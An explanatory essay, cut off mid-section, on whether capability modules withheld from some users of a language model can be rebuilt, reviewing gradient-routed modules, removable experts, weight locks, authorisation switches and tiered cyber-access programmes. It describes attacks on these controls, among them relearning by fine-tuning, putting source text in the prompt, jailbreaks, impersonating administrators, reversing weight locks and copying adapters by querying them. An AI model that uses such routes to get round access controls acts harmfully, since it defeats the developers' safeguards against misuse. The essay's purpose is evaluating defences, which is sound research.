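# Can withheld AI capability modules be reconstructed from what users are given?

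## How a model is divided into a base and modules, and what reconstruction means

Developers of large language models increasingly give different users different capabilities. A vetted laboratory might get full help with virology while an anonymous subscriber gets none. One way to do this is to keep the parameters that carry a sensitive capability in a separable part of the model and run that part only for approved users. The *base* is the part of the model that every user receives or can use. A *capability module* is a separable set of parameters that adds one capability to the base. It is a *withheld module* for any user who isn't authorised to use it. A *tier* is a level of access that determines which capabilities its users get.

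Withholding a module is useful only if users cannot get the same capability another way. Researchers have tried training the base on texts about the missing subject, training other models on the module's answers, combining models by arithmetic, and comparing one set of released weights with another. How well these methods work depends mainly on where the module's parameters are and what result the attacker would accept.

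### The case for unequal access

Models are divided this way because many questions are neither safe nor dangerous in themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does a person who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. A safety system that sees only the text of the request has to guess the user's purpose, since users can make up any context they supply. It will refuse legitimate users and let through people who split a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking ones.

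Wybitul proposes using facts about the user that are hard to fake. The system refuses these grey-zone requests by default and unlocks categories of knowledge for people who pass a check, perhaps an identity document for moderate-risk material and a biosafety certificate for high-risk material. This gives legitimate users a way past refusals they would have faced anyway, but it also requires verification for some questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that these make up 0.85% of queries even under a crude system that demands verification for everything about pathogens, and notes for comparison that one existing set of safety filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

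The scheme also ties real names to sensitive questions, and some researchers live in countries that do not issue the right certificates. Some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also needs. This overlap is the hardest problem to solve through engineering, and it affects modules as much as filters, because no division of the weights will separate two uses that draw on the same knowledge.

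A provider could enforce such a scheme in three ways. Wybitul considers separate models for separate users the most robust, because a restricted user's model lacks the forbidden knowledge, but a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of them. Filters that classify a model's outputs work today, but they are sometimes weaker than the model they monitor, and attackers exploit this. The third option, between these two, is a single model with a small expert module for each sensitive category. When the virology module switches on, for example, an outside mechanism detects it and checks whether the user has clearance. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

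The argument is neat, but it covers only attacks on the model as the provider runs it. It doesn't address whether someone could rebuild the module elsewhere. The title is also much bolder than the paper, in which Wybitul calls the module design entirely theoretical.

### Weights, adapters and experts

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, most of them arranged in matrices. The model turns text into vectors, multiplies those vectors by one matrix after another, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions improve. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of texts, starting from weights that someone has already trained. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives the *weight difference*, which researchers also call a task vector:

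ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

Anyone who has two of these three quantities can calculate the third with simple arithmetic. This becomes important once a developer starts publishing weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks. In a model of seven billion parameters, W is commonly 4,096 by 4,096, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the number in W. A *LoRA adapter* is the collection of such pairs for all the matrices the developer chose to adapt.

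Because adapters are small, a server can keep one copy of the base in memory and add a different adapter for each customer. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, AdapterSwap, which keeps one adapter per field of knowledge and restricts which adapters the model can use when it answers. A user who gets the base without one of these adapters lacks the knowledge it holds. The paper also describes Locket, whose adapters make the base refuse particular subjects, so a user who gets the base without them has all of the model's capabilities.

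A second kind of module comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of a standard language model contains a feedforward network, a block that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with several parallel blocks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Usually, developers train all the experts and the router together on all the data. Nothing in this training ties an expert to a particular subject, so deleting one would not cleanly remove the model's knowledge of virology, for example. For an expert to work as a capability module, a developer has to control which data train which expert.

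People can also move capabilities between models. *Merging* combines models by arithmetic on their weights, such as averaging, without further training. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely use it to make small models from their own large ones. *Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. Extraction is often done by distillation, which is why the two terms appear in the same disputes.

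### Where a module can sit

Most commercial models run on the developer's servers. A user sends text and gets text back, perhaps with some probabilities, but never sees the weights. The developer can log every request, limit the number of requests, close accounts, and change the terms of access at short notice. If the module is actually off for a user, the answers that user gets contain nothing from it. But authorised users receive answers produced with the module, and anyone who obtains an authorised account or buys its output can collect those answers.

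The module can instead run on the user's own device. To protect it, the developer might encrypt the parameters or run them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The owner can typically still see whatever lies outside the protected part, which may include the weights of the base, the data that pass between the base and the protected part, and the time each step takes. The owner can also run the model a million times on inputs of their choosing without any of it appearing in a server log.

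When a model's weights are published, users can see every weight and can run, alter and fine-tune the model. A developer can still leave the module out of the release. El Feghali and colleagues object that this undermines the purpose of open release, and that securely distributing the extra parameters to authorized users becomes impractical as the number of models and tiers grows. They propose publishing one set of weights, which users with a secret key can rearrange to enable a further capability. Many published models started as fine-tuned versions of an earlier published model, a *public reference copy*, and anyone who downloads both can compare them by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

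A developer might combine these arrangements by publishing the base and keeping the module on a server. An attacker can then study and retrain the base freely but can at most query the module.

### What an attacker might end up with

"Reconstructing" a module can mean recovering its exact weights. A LoRA adapter's weights are two matrices, B and A, and different pairs can have the same product BA. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. The adapter affects the model's behaviour only through BA, so an attacker who has BA has the module. An exact copy is the most complete success, because it works on every input that the original works on, including those the attacker has not tried.

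A *functional copy* performs like the original without having the same weights. Copies vary in how closely they match the original, and a single percentage can mislead. A copy that agrees with the original on 95% of questions may fail on the rare, difficult ones that made the developer withhold the module, but it may still be good enough for the attacker. Distilling a copy requires answers from a model that has the module, so a user on a lower tier cannot do it from the base's answers alone.

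*Relearning* means restoring a removed capability by fine-tuning the base on relevant data from sources other than the developer, such as textbooks, research papers or public code. Nothing leaves the developer's custody, and the new parameters need not resemble the module's. If the developer was protecting an investment or a client's private records, relearning is hardly a failure, because a competitor who does the work from public sources has taken nothing from the developer.

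But a developer withholds a virology module to keep users from having that capability, wherever they might get it. Guarding the module perfectly achieves little if an afternoon of fine-tuning on public papers gives the base the same capability.

The fair test is therefore to compare the base with a similar model that was never trained on the subject. If both need the same amount of training to learn it, withholding has reduced the risk as far as it can, and any remaining risk comes from the public literature. If the base learns much faster, it still contains traces of the subject. This is a known weakness of *unlearning*, the attempt to delete knowledge from a finished model. Wybitul notes that many such methods mask the knowledge rather than remove it.

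Relearning also requires weights that the user can train. Unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, someone who can only send questions to a server has to start from another, downloadable model. That model may acquire the capability, but whether it does is unrelated to how well the developer's module is protected.

### FlexOlmo, a model with removable experts

The Allen Institute for AI has released a model that anyone can take apart in this way. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that owners of closed data, such as hospitals and financial firms, could contribute to a model without handing the data over. They also wanted a model to be able to draw on different data for different users. For example, a company's coding assistant might use internal code only for engineers with the right role, and a model might use toxic text when helping researchers classify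 such text but not when talking to the public.

The team first trained a public base model of seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and sets up a mixture of two experts in every layer. One expert is the base's own feedforward block, which stays frozen. The other starts as a duplicate of that block, and the owner trains only this duplicate and its entry in the router, using the owner's data for 50 billion tokens. Experts trained by different owners without coordination still work together when combined, because each was trained alongside the same frozen expert. In a trial with four data sets, omitting the frozen expert from training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

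Assembly then needs no joint training. For a token with the vector x, a layer computes

y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x), with r(x) = Wᵣx

where Mᵢ is expert i, the sum runs over the few experts with the highest router scores, and the softmax turns those scores into weights. The router matrix Wᵣ has one row per expert. That row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner tunes it along with the expert. To add an expert, the operator adds its row; to remove one, the operator deletes the expert and its row. The full version has eight experts, the public one and seven others (news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit), and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion work on any one token.

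When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at everything else. They describe removal as a guarantee that the data are gone, and for the data that is right, since the owner's texts trained nothing except the owner's own module. It is not a guarantee about the capability. Some of their benchmark scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, make the difference plain:

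| Model | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Base trained further on maths only | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Base trained further on code only | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| Base trained further on news only | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| FlexOlmo with all eight experts | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The base could already write news, so an operator who withholds the news expert takes away a few points at most. The base can barely do maths, so withholding the maths expert takes away much more. Training the base on maths alone brought it to 15.8 on the code benchmarks, three quarters of the score it reached when trained on code. A user who had the maths module but not the code module might well keep most of the coding ability that the operator meant to withhold. The exact proportion should not be given much weight, because these rows measure whole models that the team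 trained further on one subject, not FlexOlmo minus one expert, and the code benchmarks are collections of short programming exercises. Still, anyone who plans to withhold a module would have to measure how much of its ability users would still have with all the remaining modules combined.

The same experiments show roughly how much performance merging loses. On the maths benchmarks in the four-set trial, the base scored 8.1, the model trained on maths scored 50.4, and a plain average of the separately trained models' weights scored 17.5. The team attributes the loss to models trained on unrelated data drifting too far apart for their average to be meaningful.

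Shi and colleagues also measured how much of an expert's training data can be extracted. They took 10,000 documents from the maths set, gave the model the opening of each, and counted a document as extracted if the model reproduced what followed almost word for word. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public base even though it had not been trained on the maths set, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. They extracted 1.6% from a model trained on the maths set alone, and 0.7%, or about 70 documents, from FlexOlmo with the maths expert included. To check that the test could detect memorisation, they also ran it on a model they had deliberately overtrained on a small data set, and extracted 60%.

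The team thinks the maths figures are probably close to a worst case, because maths was the smallest closed set and its expert was trained on its data three times, while the others were trained on theirs once. For private or sensitive records, they still recommend differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any single record.

All this concerns people who already have the expert and want the documents it was trained on. The study did not test whether a missing expert could be rebuilt from the rest of the model. The institute released FlexOlmo for download with its experts, so nothing is withheld from anyone who downloads it. Whoever operates the model chooses which experts to run, so that choice restricts users only if the operator keeps the weights on a server.

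### What the access tiers of late 2026 consist of

The large developers do sell tiered access to dangerous capabilities. As far as their public documents show, they mostly do it without modules.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for people who defend computer systems. By late November this had grown into Daybreak Trusted Access, which has two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on one's own systems and controlled research into vulnerabilities, and only organisations can apply for it. On OpenAI's mainline models, the tier affects how often the model refuses. GPT-6 Sol, for example, has standard safeguards for ordinary users and "reduced refusals" for both Daybreak tiers, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra relaxes its safeguards only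 for Red. An approved user has to turn Daybreak on for a request; otherwise the same model applies its standard safeguards. This strongly suggests that each model has one set of weights with adjustable safeguards, though OpenAI's help page does not discuss the weights.

By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber have their own names in the programming interface, and users below Red cannot access them. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval beyond Red, and selecting the Red tier in a request does not switch the user to it. The help page explains who may use these models but not how OpenAI made them. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained each one separately, fine-tuned a mainline model, or added an adapter to one. In either of the last two cases, the weight difference between the Cyber model and its mainline parent is a withheld module in the full sense.

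Anthropic has been more explicit. In April, it gave a selected group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The group began with roughly 50 partners, and CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. A parallel scheme offered vetted security professionals looser safeguards on other Claude models. On 6 October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

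The tiers differ in what their users may do. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, Defense Access covers incident response and checking vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for at most 75 people per organisation by default. Specialized Access, for at most 25, covers testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The models are the same in every tier, but the programme adjusts their safeguards by tier.

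Two AI systems can share one underlying model even when their names differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Claude Fable, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos, which is not, as two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, also states that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

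A Fable user therefore has no missing module to reconstruct. The weights that produce the user's answers also contain the capability, and safeguards restrict access to it. The attack to worry about is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on joint research with AE Studio, acknowledges that refusal training and filters leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may reach it. If a real module were switched off, a successful jailbreak could extract only the knowledge in the base. The post describes GRAM, a way of training such modules, but Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and may never do so.

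Some consumer devices run a base model with separate capability modules. In 2024 Apple described a language model of about three billion parameters that runs on the phone, with LoRA adapters of tens of megabytes each. The operating system loads and swaps these adapters for tasks such as summarising a message. They are capability modules in the strict sense, but their purpose is to make a small model good at everyday tasks. Apple did not present them as a way to withhold a dangerous capability from some of its customers.

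## Modules switched on and off on the developer's servers: GRAM

Wybitul described a modular model only in theory. A year later, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, with a detachable module for each of four specialised subjects. Their method is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

When a developer switches the virology module off for a user, that user still has the base. Whether the user can reconstruct the missing capability depends on how much virology the base already contains and how much training would restore the rest. The amount of training matters mainly if the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the base without its modules. Roland and colleagues suggest such publication as a possible use of their method.

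### Confining a subject to part of a network

During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's prediction error. It uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights and reduce the error. Normally any text can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread across the network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked part of the gradient for selected texts, so that learning from those texts went mostly into one chosen region. Deleting that region afterwards should remove most of what the texts taught.

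Cloud and colleagues tried gradient routing on a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every forest story was labelled, the older method of *data filtering* (training a new model without the unwanted texts) withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. They call the effect absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the chosen region that are useful for any forest story. The network also uses those features on the unlabelled forest stories, so its errors on them are already small and it learns little about forests outside that region.

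In an early, crude version of the method, the team routed the gradient for just 20 virology-related tokens to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that region hurt the model's predictions of general web text as badly as its predictions of virology, so the team had to repair the model with a little more training on web text. After the repair and a brief retraining on two virology documents, the *loss* (a measure of prediction error) was still 0.182 above its original level on virology, but only 0.032 above it on web text.

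Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter by blocking updates to the general-purpose weights in every layer whenever a text carried the unwanted label. To measure how much leaks when labels are missing, they trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and then deleted the Spanish region. The remaining model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

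### How GRAM trains and removes a module

GRAM keeps the ordinary feedforward network in each layer, which Roland and colleagues call the core, and places several smaller networks beside it. The layer computes

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), for i = 1 to N

Here h_in is the vector that enters the layer, E₁ is the core, and each of the other Eᵢ is one subject's auxiliary network. The switch mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. A capability module consists of one subject's auxiliary networks from all the layers. Everything else, including the cores and the attention mechanism, makes up the base. Unlike FlexOlmo, GRAM has no router, and the operator sets the switches instead.

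During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts are on and which parts change:

| Text in the batch | Parts that are on | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General | The base, and sometimes one module picked at random | Every part that is on |
| Virology | The base and the virology module | The virology module always, the base only some of the time |
| Unlabelled (one experiment only) | The base and all modules | Every part |

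Choosing modules at random during training prepares the base model to work with or without them. A small model trained without this step performed noticeably worse on general text whenever a module was on.

The "some of the time" in the second row is more important for reconstruction. In the main experiment, the base also learned from about half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's lay account simplifies this by describing the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. A GRAM base has therefore had some training on the withheld subject, and how much of what it learned remains can only be found by measuring it.

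To remove a capability, the operator sets its module's switch to 0 or deletes the module from a copy of the model. Every copy of a password-locked model still contains the capability, which stays hidden until the prompt includes a secret phrase. The GRAM switch can also be set between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues turned a module up from 0 to 1, performance on the module's subject rose steadily to about the normal level, and performance on general text did not change.

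### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models by *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. For any other model, they then ask how far through its training the baseline was when it had the same loss:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

L(s) is a curve fitted to the baseline's loss after s training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the number of steps at which the curve reaches a given loss.

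Here is an example with invented numbers. The baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its virology loss at step s is proportional to s^(−0.1) and ends at 2.50. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a virology loss of 2.625, 5% higher. The baseline reached that loss at step 10,000 × (2.50/2.625)¹⁰, or about step 6,140, so the compute ratio is 6,140/10,000, or about 0.61.

So a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in compute ratio. The ratio makes it possible to compare subjects and model sizes, but a score of 0.61 does not mean that the model can do 61% of what a virologist would ask of it. All the scores are based on how well the models predict the next token of a text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether any of their models could answer a virology question or find a software vulnerability.

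### What the modules held and what the base kept

The first experiment used Simple Stories, a collection of two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. The team trained a 26-million-parameter model with a separate module for each of four topics. For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one for each of the four topics and one with none of them. They also tested a base model trained only on general data with a LoRA adapter for each topic, which is the arrangement most developers would think of first. Finally, they tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to make its predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible.

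| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has never seen a story about aliens still predicts one quite well, because most of the story is ordinary English. This is why filtering scores 0.78 in the "removed" column. The realistic target for GRAM is therefore that score, not zero, and GRAM reached it.

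The stories illustrate these scores. The team gave each model an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote just as fluently, but about tiny silver robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

The developer picks a setting that controls how much the base learns from the withheld subject. When the base never learned from the four topics, the removed topics scored 0.69 and the kept ones 0.88. When it always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04, and the removed topics reached 0.97 after relearning. A developer who wants the best performance for authorised users therefore has to accept a base that leaves more of the withheld capability available to everyone else.

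For a more realistic test, the team trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers processed in the same way as the specialist ones, so that a model could not score well on virology just by learning what a paper looks like. Each module had 49.2 million parameters.

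GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. However, LoRA adapters on a filtered base model did about as well as GRAM. They are also simpler, and their base model is never trained on the withheld subjects. These results give a developer little reason to prefer GRAM when labels are accurate and only one subject is switched on at a time.

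The case for GRAM is stronger when labels are poor, as they usually are in collections of web text. In a separate experiment with 400-million-parameter models, the team discarded half of the labels. The filtering and LoRA methods treated unlabelled text as general text, so their base models learned the withheld subjects from it, and both scored 0.85 on those subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, apparently because of absorption, and did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The team had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, and they reported it only with all modules off, so it doesn't show how well those modules worked when on. They also discarded labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, perhaps missing virology written in unfamiliar vocabulary. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

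The team then trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using larger data sets for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the removed subjects' compute ratios fell as the models grew. The team guesses that small models improve at virology mostly by improving at English, which the base learns anyway, while large models also learn virology itself. The team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also scored unexpectedly high on the subject it kept, which the team attributes to a change in how it grouped training updates at that size.

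Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack, including virology. The ratio falls even so, because it measures the distance from a baseline that also improves with size.

### Relearning with half a million tokens

To test whether a removed capability would come back, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from the withheld subject, about half a million tokens in total. They used the same passages to fine-tune the filtered models, which had never been trained on the subject, so the comparison is fair.

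At 800 million parameters, GRAM and the LoRA design resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt appeared to have removed the capability before the test, but had only masked it. Fine-tuning brought most of the capability back, just as it had brought the removed story topics back to 0.98.

Half a million tokens is a small budget, about 1.3% of the 800-million-parameter baseline's training data on each subject. The team says that it represents a limited adversary, and that one should expect partial recovery even from filtered models if the attacker has substantially more data or computing power. They used the same budget at every model size, so by the proportions they report, it fell from over a fifth of the baseline's training data on a subject at 50 million parameters to about 0.2% at 5 billion. Larger models resisted relearning better, but the team acknowledges that the attack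 was also relatively weaker against them. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how models would resist an attacker whose budget grows with model size.

### Relearning with larger budgets

Shilov and colleagues kept training until the capability had come back. They had removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using the stricter form of gradient routing, and they counted how many tokens of biology it took to match a model that had never lost the subject:

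| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

The full training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered and routed models had to train on about two thirds as much biology as the ordinary model had, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The routed model's resistance may come partly from its being a slightly worse model in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models undertrained to the same general level, its later recovery looked like that of the model trained without biology articles.

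*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these attacks. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke some of those safeguards, so a user could have removed them by accident, but it caused no such change in the filtered models.

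Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which a small company or a determined individual could easily afford. No one has published an attack of this size on a GRAM base. Because GRAM performed similarly to filtering in the small test, it is reasonable to expect similar resistance in a large one, but a base that has learned from half of the virology batches might recover faster when the attack budget is large enough.

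O'Brien and colleagues also got round filtering without training the model. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because the abstract supplied the knowledge they lacked. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked this. But no combination of defences that they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with gradient routing to have the same weakness.

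This is less damaging when the supplied text already contains the answer, since the user could have read it there. O'Brien and colleagues even see an advantage for models on a server, because a provider could keep the sensitive knowledge in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. This would give a kind of tiered access without any capability module.

### Making the weights expensive to train

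Another defence targets fine-tuning itself. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, describes a way to alter a model so that it runs almost as before but takes much more memory or computation to train. The method replaces each feedforward network with a long chain of very thin layers that computes nearly the same function. A computer running the model can discard each layer's intermediate results as it goes, but a computer training the model needs them again to calculate the gradient, so it must store or recompute them for every layer.

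Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. The locked model took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the unlocked model took to reach the same loss, and it never reached the unlocked model's best loss. Counting the extra recomputation, they estimate that the lock makes an attacker do at least 6.4 times as much computation. They also measured a ratio of 109 in processor hours, but say that this overstates the difference for an attacker with optimised software. Locking also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%.

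Sakamoto and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker's budget is far below the cost of training a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs. Someone could also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones for about what it cost to create the lock. But only one person would have to do this, and they could then share the unlocked weights with everyone else.

The team also explains why earlier locks failed. Some rescaled the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, and an attacker who inspects the weights can easily reverse this. Others used training to search for weights that resist training, which tends to fail because the defender's own training gets stuck where the attacker's is supposed to.

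The new lock affects every subject, so a hospital that wants to adapt a published base to its own records faces the same slowdown as someone who wants to restore virology. A sixfold slowdown might discourage a hobbyist, but it would only extend an attack that takes 17 hours on two processors to a few days. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and texts, and no one has reported combining the lock with a GRAM base.

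### Combining modules, and the attacks nobody tried

Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles from a single training run, while filtering would need 16. This is useful only if modules still work when several are on together. In training, GRAM never switched on more than one module at a time, except in the experiment with missing labels. Even so, when Roland and colleagues switched on all four, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone. When they added four LoRA adapters together instead, performance fell in every category. They do not know why GRAM does better.

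The composability results cover only six of the 16 profiles: no modules, each module alone, and all four. An access system would often need one of the other ten, such as a profile with cybersecurity, Lisp and nuclear physics switched on and virology switched off. Three permitted modules might together supply some of the fourth's capability, much as maths training improved coding in the FlexOlmo tests, and these experiments would not have revealed it.

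Because modules work together without joint training, someone who has the base and steals the virology module could probably add it to the base, alongside any other modules they have. This is an inference from the experiment with all four modules on, as Roland and colleagues did not test a theft. The stolen file would be small. At two bytes per parameter, a module of the 800-million-parameter model takes up about 100 megabytes. It would work only with the base it was trained with, or a close relative, so a leak from one model should not automatically compromise the next.

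Relearning is the only reconstruction method that the team tested as an attack. Their experiments, including those in the appendices, involve some merging in the broad sense, since they summed LoRA adapters and scaled modules up and down. But they had all the modules and wanted to know how well authorised users would be served. They did not try to recover a missing module by merging the base with another model. They did not test distillation either, so the results don't show whether an authorised user could train a copy on the module's answers. Nor did they compare the weights of different versions. For GRAM that comparison would be trivial, because a release with the virology module and a release without it differ by exactly that module, so publishing both also publishes the module.

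### Guarding the switch

Everything so far assumes that switching a module off really disables it. Huang and Singh (2026) studied this assumption in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They froze two existing mixture-of-experts models and added 16 private experts in each of two layers. For every request, a trusted system outside the model decides whether the user is authorised. In those layers, authorised requests can use only the private experts, and all other requests can use only the original ones. This restriction is applied before the router chooses experts, so nothing in the prompt can affect it. If the authorisation is missing or garbled, the system treats it as a refusal.

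Huang and Singh attacked the switch with 64 scenarios, including prompts that impersonated administrators, malformed credentials, and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. Using independent monitors attached to the experts, they confirmed that no private expert ran in the 96 cases where the system should have refused access. With a LoRA adapter behind a similar switch, their monitors recorded 1,225 adapter calls during requests that should have had none, compared with about 2.9 million during authorised requests. The unauthorised calls were a tiny proportion, but they show that a switch can appear to work without stopping every computation.

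The guarantee is deliberately narrow. It assumes that the attacker controls the text of requests but cannot touch the weights, the software or the machine that runs them. Huang and Singh did not examine whether response times or memory use could leak information, and they exclude authorised users who pass on what they receive. Most importantly, they do not claim that the base model lacks the capability. Their private experts raised one model's score on a test of using software tools from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another set of tool-use problems, the experts made practically no difference (15.0% without them, 14.4% with them), so the switch withheld nothing of value there even though it worked perfectly.

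GRAM's experiments measure what remains in the base model, but they do not test whether the switch that turns modules on and off works. Huang and Singh test the switch without changing the base model. A developer would need both kinds of evidence. If the base model leaves the server, however, only evidence about what remains in it is still relevant, because anyone with the weights can ignore the authorisation system.

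### Knowledge that a model could work out for itself

Roland and colleagues say they have not tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models, and that building it into a production system would add complexity that developers may not want. They also don't know how later training the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant would affect the separation, which it could strengthen or weaken. This gap is serious because nearly every model the public uses has had such training, and a few thousand carelessly chosen examples about viruses might teach the base some of what the module was meant to hold.

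Some capabilities may not be separable. A model that understands cell biology, genetics and laboratory methods already has much of what virology requires. Removing this shared knowledge would harm the base model, but leaving it in makes the module easier to replace, and filtering has the same problem.

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and derive missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both methods would still help. A model that must first read large amounts of virology needs more computing power than one that already knows it, and a developer who runs the model can monitor what users give it and step in before it gives dangerous instructions.

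This is a fair answer for a model on a server, but it means that the module is no longer enough by itself. The developer must again monitor text and guess at users' purposes, which modules were supposed to make less necessary. The answer mostly fails for a published base, because nobody is monitoring its use and only the added difficulty remains. The experiments cannot settle how great that difficulty would be, because their largest model has 5 billion parameters and the objection concerns models capable enough to do original research.

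## Copying an adapter by querying it: StolenLoRA

The GRAM experiments left open whether someone who has the base model could copy a module by querying it. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image classifiers. The base model is public, but the attacker can access the private LoRA adapter only through queries, and tries to build a functional copy of the adapted model.

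The attack requires the module's answers, so the danger to a tiered system comes from approved users, any of whom could copy the module and share the copy.

### Why a known base makes copying cheaper

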